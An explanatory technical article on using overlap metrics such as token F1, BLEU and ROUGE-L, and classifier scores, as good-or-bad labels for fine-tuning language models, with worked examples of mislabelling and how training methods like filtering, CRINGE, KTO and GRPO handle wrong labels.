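# Overlap metrics and classifier scores as good-or-bad labels for fine-tuning language models

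## How a similarity score becomes a good-or-bad label

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large collection of writing. In fine-tuning on feedback, the model writes responses to prompts, a person or a program judges them, and a training algorithm makes the model more likely to write responses like those judged good. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains on those predictions.

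A cheaper method needs no rater during training. A program computes how similar each response is to a reference answer, which somebody wrote or selected beforehand, and uses the score to label the response good or bad. The label is an overlap label if the program measures similarity by counting shared words or word sequences, and a classifier label if the score is instead a probability from a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories.

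The appeal of automatic scores is mostly practical. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020), a survey of ways to judge machine-written text, describes human evaluation as costly, slow and not always repeatable, and automatic metrics as fast. The difference in cost is much larger during training, because the model produces a great many responses to grade. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2026), Wan, Wang and colleagues trained a model to search the web before answering questions. The model attempted 64 questions eight times each at each of 320 training steps, which comes to about 164,000 attempts to grade. The paper calls human feedback at this stage "extremely costly and inefficient".

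Reference answers also cost money, but only once. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built *SQuAD*, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, by paying crowdworkers $9 an hour to write up to five questions every four minutes and mark the answers in the passages. Each question and answer therefore cost at least 12 cents, and anyone can reuse the set.

### The metrics

Exact match is the strictest of the common scores. The program first normalises both texts, usually by putting them in lower case and removing punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". For a response $a$ and a set of reference answers $R$,

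$$\text{EM}(a, R) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \text{ equals some } r \in R \text{ after normalisation} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Token F1 gives partial credit. Precision $P$ is the share of the response's words that also occur in the reference, recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that occur in the response, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$P = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in response}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in reference}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

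When there are several reference answers, Rajpurkar and colleagues use the highest F1 score. They count every occurrence of a repeated word, whereas Wan and colleagues define F1 over sets of words, so repetition makes no difference. Two programs that both report "F1" can therefore give the same response different scores.

BLEU comes from machine translation and looks at word sequences as well as single words. Let $p_n$ be the share of the response's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, where each sequence in the reference can match only once. For a response of $c$ words and a reference of $r$ words,

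$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r. \end{cases}$$

BP is the brevity penalty, which keeps a response from scoring well with just a few safe words. It multiplies the score of a five-word response to a ten-word reference by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. Translation researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set before computing BLEU. When BLEU is computed on a single response, the score is 0 if the response shares no four-word sequence with the reference, and a one-word answer such as "1889" has no four-word sequences at all. People therefore use a smoothed variant to score single responses.

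ROUGE-L, from summarisation, uses the longest common subsequence (LCS): the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its usual form is again a harmonic mean:

$$P_L = \frac{\text{LCS}(a, r)}{\text{words in } a}, \qquad R_L = \frac{\text{LCS}(a, r)}{\text{words in } r}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2 P_L R_L}{P_L + R_L}.$$

The reference "The capital of France is Paris" and the response "Paris is the capital of France" have the same meaning and use the same words in a different order. Token F1 is 1.0, ROUGE-L is 0.67 (the longest common subsequence is "the capital of France", four words of six), BLEU is 0.56 and exact match is 0.

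All four depend on the wording. When the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU is higher for "people like visiting places abroad" than for "consumers prefer imported cars". Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) use this example in *BERTScore* to motivate a metric that depends less on exact wording. BERTScore uses a language model to represent each token (a word or piece of a word) in both texts as a list of numbers reflecting its meaning in context. It pairs every token with the most similar token in the other text, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Averaging these similarities over the response's tokens gives a precision, averaging over the reference's tokens gives a recall, and the harmonic mean combines them as before.

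### From score to label

The procedure has three steps:

1. Score the response against the reference answer, or against each of several reference answers, keeping the best score.
2. Compare the score with a threshold. A response at or above it gets the label "good", and any other response gets "bad".
3. Pass the response and its label to the training algorithm, which makes responses like the good ones more likely and, in many methods, responses like the bad ones less likely.

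Suppose the question is "When was the Eiffel Tower completed?", the reference answer is "1889", and the threshold is a token F1 of 0.5.

| Response | Exact match | Token F1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1889" | 1 | 1.0 | good |
| "It was completed in 1889" | 0 | 0.33 | bad |
| "1887" | 0 | 0 | bad |

The second response has five words, one of which is in the reference, so its precision is 1/5. Its recall is 1, because it contains the whole reference. The harmonic mean is 2 × 0.2 × 1 / 1.2, or 0.33. The response is correct, but after step 2 it has the same label as a wrong year, so the training algorithm cannot distinguish the two.

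None of these metrics was originally meant to label single responses. Rajpurkar and colleagues averaged exact match and F1 over all their questions to compare systems, and BLEU pools its counts across the test set for the same purpose. An average can rank two systems correctly even if many individual scores are wrong, as long as the errors affect both systems equally. But labeling uses each score separately, so each error goes into the training data.

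### False rejections and false acceptances

A label is wrong if it marks an acceptable response "bad" (a false rejection), as with the full sentence about the Eiffel Tower, or an unacceptable response "good" (a false acceptance). Wan and colleagues compared F1 with the verdicts of a language model acting as grader on 1,176 questions and found many errors of both kinds. "Autocrat" scores 0 against the reference "one person" when the question is who makes decisions in an autocracy. For a film director's birthday, "June 16, 1909" scores 0.67 against the correct "June 16, 1911" because two of the three words match. Some errors come from the normalisation. Wan and colleagues list "2,732" as scoring 0 against "2732", although the two would match if the program deleted the comma.

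Raising the threshold can only turn good labels into bad ones, so false acceptances fall or stay level while false rejections rise or stay level. For some pairs of answers, no threshold labels both correctly. Rajpurkar and colleagues give "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough" as two human answers that differ only in an inessential phrase. Their F1 is 0.67, the same score as the wrong birthday, so any threshold that accepts the longer monsoon answer also accepts 1909.

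Whether a rejection is false depends on what counts as acceptable. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) separates two standards that researchers often conflate. (A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or made up.) Under reference faithfulness, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under factual correctness, it fails only if it contradicts the reference or includes a specific claim that is untrue. If the reference is "1889", the answer "1889, for the World's Fair in Paris" fails reference faithfulness but passes factual correctness. Factual correctness is the natural standard for a model meant to answer questions correctly, so a bad label on that answer is a false rejection. For a model that must summarise a document without adding anything, the builder may want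 faithfulness instead.

Papers in this literature use "false positive" in opposite senses. Researchers on hallucination are looking for bad answers, so they call the bad label "positive". In Valjakka and colleagues' results, a false positive is a correct answer that the labeller marks as hallucinated, or a false rejection, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable answers that the labeller rejects. Wan and colleagues use the term for wrong answers that F1 rewards, which are false acceptances.

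### Where thresholds come from

The cutoff comes mostly from convention. Researchers who build hallucination detectors need labelled answers, and they make the labels by the first two steps above, but use them for testing instead of training. Valjakka and colleagues collected the rules in several such papers from 2024. Qiu and Miikkulainen count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L is greater than 0.3. Chen and colleagues require more than 0.5, and separately report results for a cosine similarity above 0.9 between answer and reference. Duan and colleagues use 0.5 for either ROUGE-L or sentence similarity. Yin and colleagues require at least 0.5 in their main experiments and check their results at 0.3. Valjakka and colleagues also test an entailment classifier, which estimates the probability that one text follows from another, with a cutoff of 0.5.

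These differences change the label an answer gets. "It was completed in 1889" has a ROUGE-L of 0.33, so it is correct under Qiu and Miikkulainen's rule but a hallucination under Chen and colleagues' rule. The fuller date "31 March 1889" scores exactly 0.5, so it passes if the rule is "at least 0.5" and fails if it is "greater than 0.5".

A threshold of 0.5 seems to have no justification beyond being the middle of the scale. A token F1 of 0.5 does not mean that the answer has an even chance of being right. Valjakka and colleagues tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 to find which best reproduced human judgments on 900 answers, 300 from each of three small language models. For ROUGE-L, the best thresholds for the three models were 0.06, 0.07 and 0.03, with the lowest for the model that wrote longer answers. All three are far below the published thresholds, and even at these values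 agreement with the human labels was only moderate. The best threshold would differ for other questions and models, so 0.06 is no better than 0.5 as a universal threshold.

Nor does a threshold carry over from one metric to another. For BERTScore, the best cuts on the same answers were 0.84 and 0.85. BERTScore can in principle run from −1 to 1, but Zhang and colleagues observed that real scores fall in a much narrower range. They offer a rescaled version to make the numbers easier to read:

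$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - b}{1 - b},$$

where $b$ is the average score of a million pairs of unrelated sentences. If $b$ were 0.85, a raw score of 0.90 would become 0.33. The order of responses stays as it was, but with the threshold fixed at 0.5 the label flips from good to bad. Anyone who copies a BERTScore threshold from another project needs to know which version produced it.

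### Labels, graded rewards and rankings

Reinforcement learning can use any number as a reward, so some builders skip the threshold and use the raw score. Search agents (language models trained to look things up before answering) have been trained with both binary and graded rewards. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* that the reward for the agent Search-R1 is exact match, which is already a binary label because the score is always 0 or 1. Wan and colleagues' initial agent used the raw token F1 score, and they name seven earlier projects that did the same. With this graded reward, a response with an F1 of 0.33 earns a third of what a perfect match earns.

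A ranking records which of two responses is better without grading either one. Direct preference optimization, a widely used training method, trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one dispreferred.

The same scores can produce a binary label, a graded reward or a ranking, and these are not equivalent. For "It was completed in 1889" and "1887", a threshold of 0.5 labels both answers "bad", the graded rewards are 0.33 and 0, and the ranking puts the correct sentence first. Here the threshold discards the only useful information in the scores, which is that the correct answer scored higher. On another pair a threshold may do no harm, or even help. A graded reward gives the wrong birthday twice as much credit as the correct sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and a threshold of 0.7 would at least give the birthday none.

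Human raters, too, can either judge texts singly or compare them. Celikyilmaz and colleagues report that good-or-bad votes and scale ratings on single texts can both be inconsistent, and that raters sometimes agree more when they choose between two texts. But such a choice shows only relative quality. For example, a rater may prefer "1887" to "1787" because it is nearer the correct year, even though both answers are wrong. A builder therefore cannot get good-or-bad labels from rankings alone, whether the rankings come from people or from a formula.

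## How training methods use the label

How much harm a wrong label does depends on the training algorithm. For example, a token F1 threshold of 0.5 labels the correct response "It was completed in 1889" as bad. Filtering only discards this response, while the CRINGE loss, KTO and GRPO all lower the probability that the model will write it again.

Below, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response, and $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability the current model assigns to $y$ given $x$. The model generates one token at a time, so this probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

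### Filtering

In filtering, the builder throws away every response with a bad label and trains on the rest in the ordinary way, by raising the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{filter}} = -\sum_{y \text{ labelled good}} \log \pi_\theta(y|x).$$

The Eiffel Tower sentence isn't in the sum, so training doesn't directly lower its probability. That probability may still fall a little, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one and training on "1889" raises the probability of that response. The main drawback is lost data. If the label rejects 30% of acceptable responses, the builder has paid to generate responses that go unused. A question also drops out of training when no response to it reaches the threshold.

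Filtering does not protect against false acceptances in this way. The wrong birthday with an F1 of 0.67 becomes an example for the model to imitate, with the same weight as a correct answer. A builder who filters therefore has some reason to set a high threshold and sample more responses to replace the rejected ones. A high threshold is riskier with the other three methods because each additional false rejection becomes a negative example.

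### The CRINGE loss

Filtering also discards whatever the model could learn from truly bad responses. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, proposed a way to train on both kinds (the name abbreviates "contrastive iterative negative generation"). Good responses get the ordinary loss. For a bad response, the algorithm goes through the text token by token:

1. The model scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. Call the score of the token that the bad response actually contains $s^-$.
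2. The algorithm takes the $k$ highest-scoring candidates, leaving out the bad response's own token, and draws one of them at random, favouring the more probable ones. Call its score $s^+$.
3. The loss compares the two scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cr}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,s^- - s^+}\right).$$

The total loss is the ordinary loss on good responses plus $\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cr}}$. The builder chooses $\alpha$ to set how much the bad responses count.

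Each update lowers $s^-$ and raises $s^+$ in proportion to $\sigma(s^- - s^+)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ lies between 0 and 1. This factor is 0.5 if the two scores are equal, 0.95 if the bad token's score is 3 higher, and 0.05 if it is 3 lower. The updates are therefore largest when the bad token's score is far above the good token's, which is sensible if the label is right.

The algorithm handles the falsely rejected sentence about as badly as it could. Suppose it has reached the year, treated here as one token for simplicity. A model that has learned the answer gives "1889" a high score after "It was completed in". The algorithm must choose an alternative from the other leading candidates, which are probably years too, such as "1887". The update then lowers the score of the right year and raises the score of a wrong one, and it is stronger the better the model had learned the fact.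 The algorithm treats the words "It was completed in" the same way, though a builder who wants bare answers may not mind that.

The method works well with better labels. Adolphs and colleagues tested it on about 22,000 conversations in which people had marked each of the model's replies good or bad. The average token F1 against human-written replies rose from 14.9 to 17.8 on a scale of 100. Unlikelihood training, an older method that lowers the probability of bad tokens without contrasting them with anything, reached 17.5. In a test on toxic prompts, the share of safe replies rose from 59.4% to 94.5% after one round, and to 99.9% when the model also trained on its own new replies. The same classifier labelled those replies and measured the result. Adolphs and colleagues note that the quality of the labels limits what the method can achieve.

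### KTO

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also trains on single responses, each marked desirable or undesirable. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

The method keeps a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and measures how much more probable a response has become since then:

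$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x).$$

The value of a response depends on its label:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable.} \end{cases}$$

Training minimises the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two weights applies, which maximises the average value. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the value levels off.

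The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the current model has drifted from the frozen copy. It is the KL divergence between the two, which is the average of $r_\theta$ over the current model's own responses. A desirable response counts as a gain only to the extent that its $r_\theta$ exceeds $z_0$, so a blunt change that raises the probability of many responses at once achieves little. Sampling fresh responses to compute $z_0$ would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues pair each prompt in a batch with a response to a different prompt, average $r_\theta$ over these mismatched pairs, and use zero if the average is negative.

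For the falsely rejected sentence, the size of the downward push is proportional to

$$\lambda_U\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big), \qquad z = r_\theta(x,y) - z_0.$$

At the first step the model and its frozen copy are identical, so $z = 0$ and the factor $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is 0.25, its maximum. "It was completed in 1889" and "1887" therefore get equally strong pushes at first. The push weakens slowly as the response becomes less probable. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no drift, the factor is still about 0.10 when the sentence is $e^{20}$ (roughly 500 million) times less probable than at the start.

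Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the push also fades when a response has become much more probable during training despite a bad label, which may protect against some labelling errors. But this helps our sentence only if training on other responses has already made it much more probable. They also prove that, when good and bad labels are weighted equally, KTO resolves contradictory preferences in favour of the majority. That is useful when raters disagree, but an overlap metric labels the same sentence bad every time, so there are no good labels to outvote the bad ones.

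The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are mainly there to balance the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, $n_D$ and $n_U$. Ethayarajh and colleagues found it best to keep

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}.$$

The documentation for Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* recommends a ratio between 1 and 4/3 and sets both weights to 1 by default. The weights matter for overlap labels because a strict threshold can easily produce far more bad labels than good ones. With 1,000 good and 4,000 bad labels and $\lambda_U = 1$, the first rule gives a $\lambda_D$ between 4 and 6. The weights correct only for the counts, so if 1,000 of the 4,000 bad labels are false rejections, they get the same weight as the other 3,000.

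A model apparently loses little by learning from labels on single responses instead of pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues split human preference pairs, marking the preferred response desirable and the other undesirable. They trained Mistral-7B and had GPT-4 compare its outputs with reference outputs. The model trained with KTO won 65% of the comparisons, and 63% when it saw only one response per prompt. The model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the intact pairs, won 60%, though the error margins of nearly four points overlap. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) also matched DPO on paired data with a method that learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. These experiments show that binary labels can work, but their labels did not come from an overlap metric.

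When feedback comes as scores, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest marking everything above a threshold desirable and everything below it undesirable, and giving extreme scores more weight. The weighting would help here. If the weight were the distance from a threshold of 0.5, the Eiffel Tower sentence would get 0.17 and "1887" would get 0.5, so the correct answer would have about a third as much weight as "1887".

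### GRPO

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) judges each response against other responses to the same prompt. The model writes a group of $G$ responses, a program gives each a reward $R_i$, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{D},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward and $D$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

Training raises the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in responses with a negative advantage, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Here are five responses to the Eiffel Tower question, first with the label as the reward and then with the raw F1 score.

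| Response | Label | Advantage from label | Token F1 | Advantage from F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1889" | 1 | +2.00 | 1.00 | +1.89 |
| "It was completed in 1889" | 0 | −0.50 | 0.33 | +0.17 |
| "1887" | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.69 |
| "1900" | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.69 |
| "1925" | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.69 |

The labels have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.4$. The accepted response has an advantage of $(1 - 0.2)/0.4 = 2$, and each rejected one has an advantage of $(0 - 0.2)/0.4 = -0.5$. If the second response had been labeled correctly, both correct answers would have an advantage of 1.22.

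The penalty for a false rejection depends on the rest of the group. If a share $p$ of the group has good labels, a rejected response has an advantage of

$$A_{\text{bad}} = \frac{0 - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

A response labelled bad gets a value of −0.5 when one response in five is labelled good, and −2 when four in five are. So as the model produces more responses that pass, training pushes down harder on the occasional correct response that is labelled bad because of its unexpected form.

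When all the labels in a group are the same, whether 0 or 1, each reward equals the mean and all the advantages are zero. (Programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The group then has a zero gradient, apart from any separate penalty for drifting from the starting model. A model that always answers in full sentences may fall below the threshold five times out of five. These false rejections do no direct damage, but the model learns nothing from the question. If one of the five answers is instead a bare "1889", it passes, and the four correct sentences become negative examples.

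A graded score changes this, because GRPO already splits a group into responses above and below its average, so the threshold varies with the group. With raw F1, the average in the table is 0.27, and the full sentence scores just above it and gets a small positive advantage. If the group contained two bare "1889" answers and two wrong years, the average would be 0.47 and the same sentence would get an advantage of −0.29.

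Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the absolute score irrelevant. In a group with scores 0.33, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the top response gets +2, as if it had scored 1. The full sentence therefore gets a high reward when the group contains no bare answer, but the wrong birthday would also get +2 if the other responses all scored 0. An absolute threshold of 0.7 would have left the example group without a gradient, because every score is below it. Which of these errors is more common depends on the data, and results from trained models are better evidence for choosing between exact match and F1.

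### Simulated feedback from BLEU and reference answers

Researchers trained models on coarse versions of overlap scores well before KTO and GRPO, though usually to simulate human ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) tested whether a translation model could improve from ratings of its own translations. ("Bandit" means that the learner sees a score only for the output it produced.) They first trained models on about 190,000 sentence pairs from TED talks. They then had the models translate about 165,000 more sentences and trained them on a smoothed BLEU score for each translation in place of a human rating. This second stage raised average sentence BLEU by 2.82 points from 38.26 for German to English, and by 1.08 points from 32.79 for Chinese to English.

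Nguyen and colleagues then distorted the scores in three ways to make them resemble human ratings. To make them coarser, they rounded each score $s$ to one of $g+1$ levels. At $g = 1$ every score becomes 0 or 1, which is an overlap label with a threshold of 0.5. The models still improved by at least a point, and rounding to six or more levels did no harm. But on a separate test set, very coarse scores hurt performance.

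Nguyen and colleagues used 7,200 sentences, each rated by several people, to estimate how much individual raters vary. Adding random errors of that size to the scores reduced the gains by about 30%. Skew usually did less damage. They simulated it by replacing $s$ with $s^\rho$, where a $\rho$ above 1 imitates a harsh rater. Most settings preserved at least 90% of the gain, but $\rho = 4$, which turns a score of 0.3 into 0.008, reduced it by up to 35%. Applying a cutoff to a harsh rater's scores is equivalent to applying a higher cutoff to the original scores. For example, $s^4$ reaches 0.5 only when $s$ reaches 0.84.

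These results are encouraging about the information lost in rounding, but they provide little evidence about false rejections. BLEU was used both to compute the reward and to measure success, so a good translation in unexpected words counted as poor in both training and evaluation. Over 95% of the sentences in the feedback stage had already appeared in the first stage of training, so the separate test set is the better guide to what the models learned.

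Naradowsky, Zhang and Duh (2020), in *Machine Translation System Selection from Bandit Feedback*, applied the same distortions to a different task. Their algorithms chose among eight finished German-to-English systems without fine-tuning them. The paper describes skew as the most harmful distortion, and it was for two of the three algorithms. Compared with undistorted feedback, skew lowered BLEU from 48.9 to 45.2 for one and from 35.0 to 33.1 for the other. For the third algorithm, BLEU rose slightly, from 50.1 to 51.0. The finding is therefore mixed even for selecting systems, and it may not transfer to fine-tuning.

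Campos, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Conversational Question Answering Systems after Deployment using Feedback-Weighted Learning*, simulated user feedback on a system that answers questions by selecting a passage from a text. The simulated user marks an answer correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly. They trained a first version of the system on 10% of the QuAC dataset and used the other 90% for simulated feedback. F1 rose from 49.0 to 53.1, compared with 55.1 for a system trained directly on the reference answers. When the feedback came from conversations about travel, a new subject for the system, F1 rose from 35.6 to 47.2 and matched training on the reference answers.

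Campos and colleagues describe this feedback as always accurate. That is true only if every other selection is wrong. Under their rule "movement of the monsoon trough" is incorrect when the reference is "monsoon trough", so the simulated user makes false rejections too. The training method may explain why these did so little harm. It samples several answers to each question and weights each one by

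$$\omega(y) = \frac{e^{\pm\beta}}{\hat{q}(y|x)},$$

with a plus sign for correct answers and a minus sign for incorrect ones, where $\hat{q}$ is the probability of sampling the answer. Campos and colleagues set $\beta$ to 76, so a correct answer outweighs an incorrect one by a factor of around $e^{152}$. Whenever at least one sampled answer is correct, the method is in practice a filter, and a false rejection is only lost data.

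### Thresholds in recent training data

Few recent studies seem to label KTO or DPO data by cutting an overlap metric at a threshold. The closest match is about images. *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models* (2026) sets the threshold at a percentile of the observed scores, typically the median, and treats everything at or above it as desirable. A cut at the median guarantees a balanced dataset, whatever the quality of the outputs. If 80% of the outputs were acceptable, it would still mark half of them undesirable, so at least 30% of all outputs would be acceptable but labeled undesirable.

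For text, developers more often have a language model score the responses and then form pairs. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. For safety data, the best response must score above 3 out of 5 and lead by at least 1 point. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a similar rule, with a lead of at least 1.0 on a score that combines a judge model's ratings with language and length. This rule produced 12,204 pairs for the smaller of two models, without human labels because the project lacked the resources. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) pairs two replies only if their scores differ by more than a set amount.

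Requiring a minimum lead between the preferred and rejected responses excludes pairs with close scores, whereas a threshold of 0.5 on single responses labels responses scoring 0.49 and 0.51 differently. But a preferred response can have a large lead and still be poor. *AIR* (2025) compares DPO training on two sets of pairs with comparable leads, one with preferred responses scoring at least 8 and the other with preferred responses scoring at most 6. Training on the higher-scoring set gave results 9.35 points better overall.

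Preference pairs can also be converted into binary labels. *Aligning Extraction and Generation for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes splitting a paired dataset for KTO, which then performed on par with DPO. This conversion has the same problem as rankings, because even when both answers are correct, the worse one is labeled undesirable.

Training methods that use overlap metrics tend to use them as raw rewards. *BLEUBERI* (2025) uses BLEU this way for instruction following, and Solway (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning without Human Feedback for Last Mile Fine-Tuning*, lists several earlier summarisation systems that did the same with ROUGE. Solway's own method needs no threshold to separate good examples from bad. It treats the reference summaries as good and makes bad examples by corrupting the data, for instance by shuffling the words of a summary or attaching it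 to the wrong text. A reward model learns to tell the two apart, and the language model trains on its scores. On news summaries, the method scored 0.48 on a learned quality metric. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.37, or 0.49 when the model's output was cut off at the first line break.

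## What behaviour overlap labels reward

Training makes a model write more of whatever gets a good label. An overlap label depends on a response's length and wording as well as its correctness. Simple arithmetic shows how much length and wording matter. Experiments on search agents show what models learn from exact match and F1, but their results conflict on which is the better reward.

### A limit on length

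Suppose the reference has $k$ words and a response of $n$ words contains all of them. Its recall is 1 and its precision is $k/n$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot k/n}{1 + k/n} = \frac{2k}{n+k}.$$

The response passes a threshold $t$ if $2k/(n+k) \ge t$, which rearranges to

$$n \le \frac{k(2-t)}{t}.$$

A response longer than the reference gets the highest ROUGE-L F1 score possible for its length when it contains all the reference's words in their original order. That maximum falls as the response gets longer, so if a good label requires a fixed minimum score, responses beyond a certain length can't get one, however accurate they are.

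| Threshold | Longest passing response, in words per reference word |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.06 | 32 |

One extra word can therefore flip a label. With a threshold of 0.3, "It was completed in 1889" just passes, but "It was finally completed in 1889" scores 0.29 and fails. The 0.06 in the last row is one of the ROUGE-L thresholds that best matched human labels in Valjakka and colleagues' data, which it did by practically removing the limit on length.

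In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues (2025) describe a model that was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and answered "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference was "1813", so the twelve-word answer has a ROUGE-L score of 2/13, or 0.15. They found that ROUGE's most frequent error was penalising correct but wordy answers, and that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 whether or not they were right. Long answers score low because a 100-word answer needs a reference of at least 18 words to reach 0.3, and references in question-answering datasets are usually names, dates or short phrases.

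F1 also penalizes responses that are too short, because swapping the response and the reference doesn't change the score. If the stored reference were "It was completed in 1889", the answer "1889" would score 0.33 and fail a threshold of 0.5. To pass at that threshold, a response must have between a third and three times as many words as the reference. The length of the references therefore limits the length of the model's answers, which the people who wrote them probably didn't intend.

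### Wrong answers that pass

Overlap metrics give every word the same weight, including words that reverse the meaning. If the reference is "1889", the response "not 1889" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. The correct response "It was completed in 1889" has an F1 of only 0.33. A threshold of 0.5 therefore accepts the wrong response and rejects the correct one, and no other threshold would accept only the correct one.

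The problem gets worse as answers get longer, because each word makes up a smaller share of the text. A response that copies a reference of $L$ words but replaces one of them with a word not in the reference has an F1 of $(L-1)/L$. If it instead copies the whole reference and inserts one extra word, its F1 is $2L/(2L+1)$. For the 14-word reference "Eiffel and his engineers completed it in March 1889 after two years of work", these scores are $13/14 \approx 0.93$ and $28/29 \approx 0.97$.

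| Response | Correct? | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Eiffel and his engineers completed it in March 1789 after two years of work" | no | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| "Eiffel and his engineers never completed it in March 1889 after two years of work" | no | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| "Work on it finished in 1889" | yes | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |

A builder would have to set the F1 threshold above 0.97 to reject both wrong answers, and almost nothing except a copy of the reference would then pass. Some errors would still get through. "Lyon is north of Paris" has an F1 of 1 against the reference "Paris is north of Lyon", and its ROUGE-L of 0.6 passes a threshold of 0.5.

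Overlap metrics can mislabel short answers in the same way. Janiak and colleagues report that a model answered "23 episodes" when the reference was "24 episodes". Half the words match, so the score is 0.5 and the answer passes the 0.3 threshold they used.

The length limit also allows guessing. If a response lists $c$ different guesses, each as long as the reference, and one is right, its F1 is $2/(c+1)$. It can therefore list three guesses and still pass at a threshold of 0.5, or five at 0.3. At 0.5, "1887 1888 1889" gets a good label if one of the years is right, so a model that is unsure of the year does better by listing all three than by choosing one. Exact match gives no credit for lists, negations or changed numbers, but it also rejects every correct answer whose form differs from the reference.

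### How much of the label is just length

Janiak and colleagues measured how well an answer's length predicts its label. They had two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answer about 11,600 questions from three datasets. They labelled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge, which matched human judgments much more closely than ROUGE-L did. They then used the number of tokens in an answer as a hallucination detector, treating longer answers as more suspect.

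The usual measure for such a detector is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. These are the averages over the three datasets for length alone:

| Model and prompt | Predicting the ROUGE-L label | Predicting the judge's label |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no example answers | 0.908 | 0.644 |
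| Mistral, five example answers | 0.865 | 0.693 |
| Llama, no example answers | 0.790 | 0.643 |
| Llama, five example answers | 0.692 | 0.671 |

For Mistral without examples, the ROUGE-L label largely measures length. The prompt asked for answers "as briefly as possible", but the model often wrote long ones. Five examples of short answers narrowed the gap, and nearly closed it for Llama. An overlap label is therefore less misleading when the model already writes answers in the same form as the references.

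Length does carry some information about correctness, since it helps predict even the judge's labels. Wrong answers in these data tended to be longer. With five examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 against the judge's labels for Mistral. Several more elaborate detectors did worse, including Eigenscore (0.694), which measures how consistent the model's internal representations are across several answers, and perplexity (0.635), which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers vary, did slightly better at 0.732. For Llama, the variation in length across the ten samples scored 0.751, about level with Eigenscore at 0.747 but below perplexity at 0.784.

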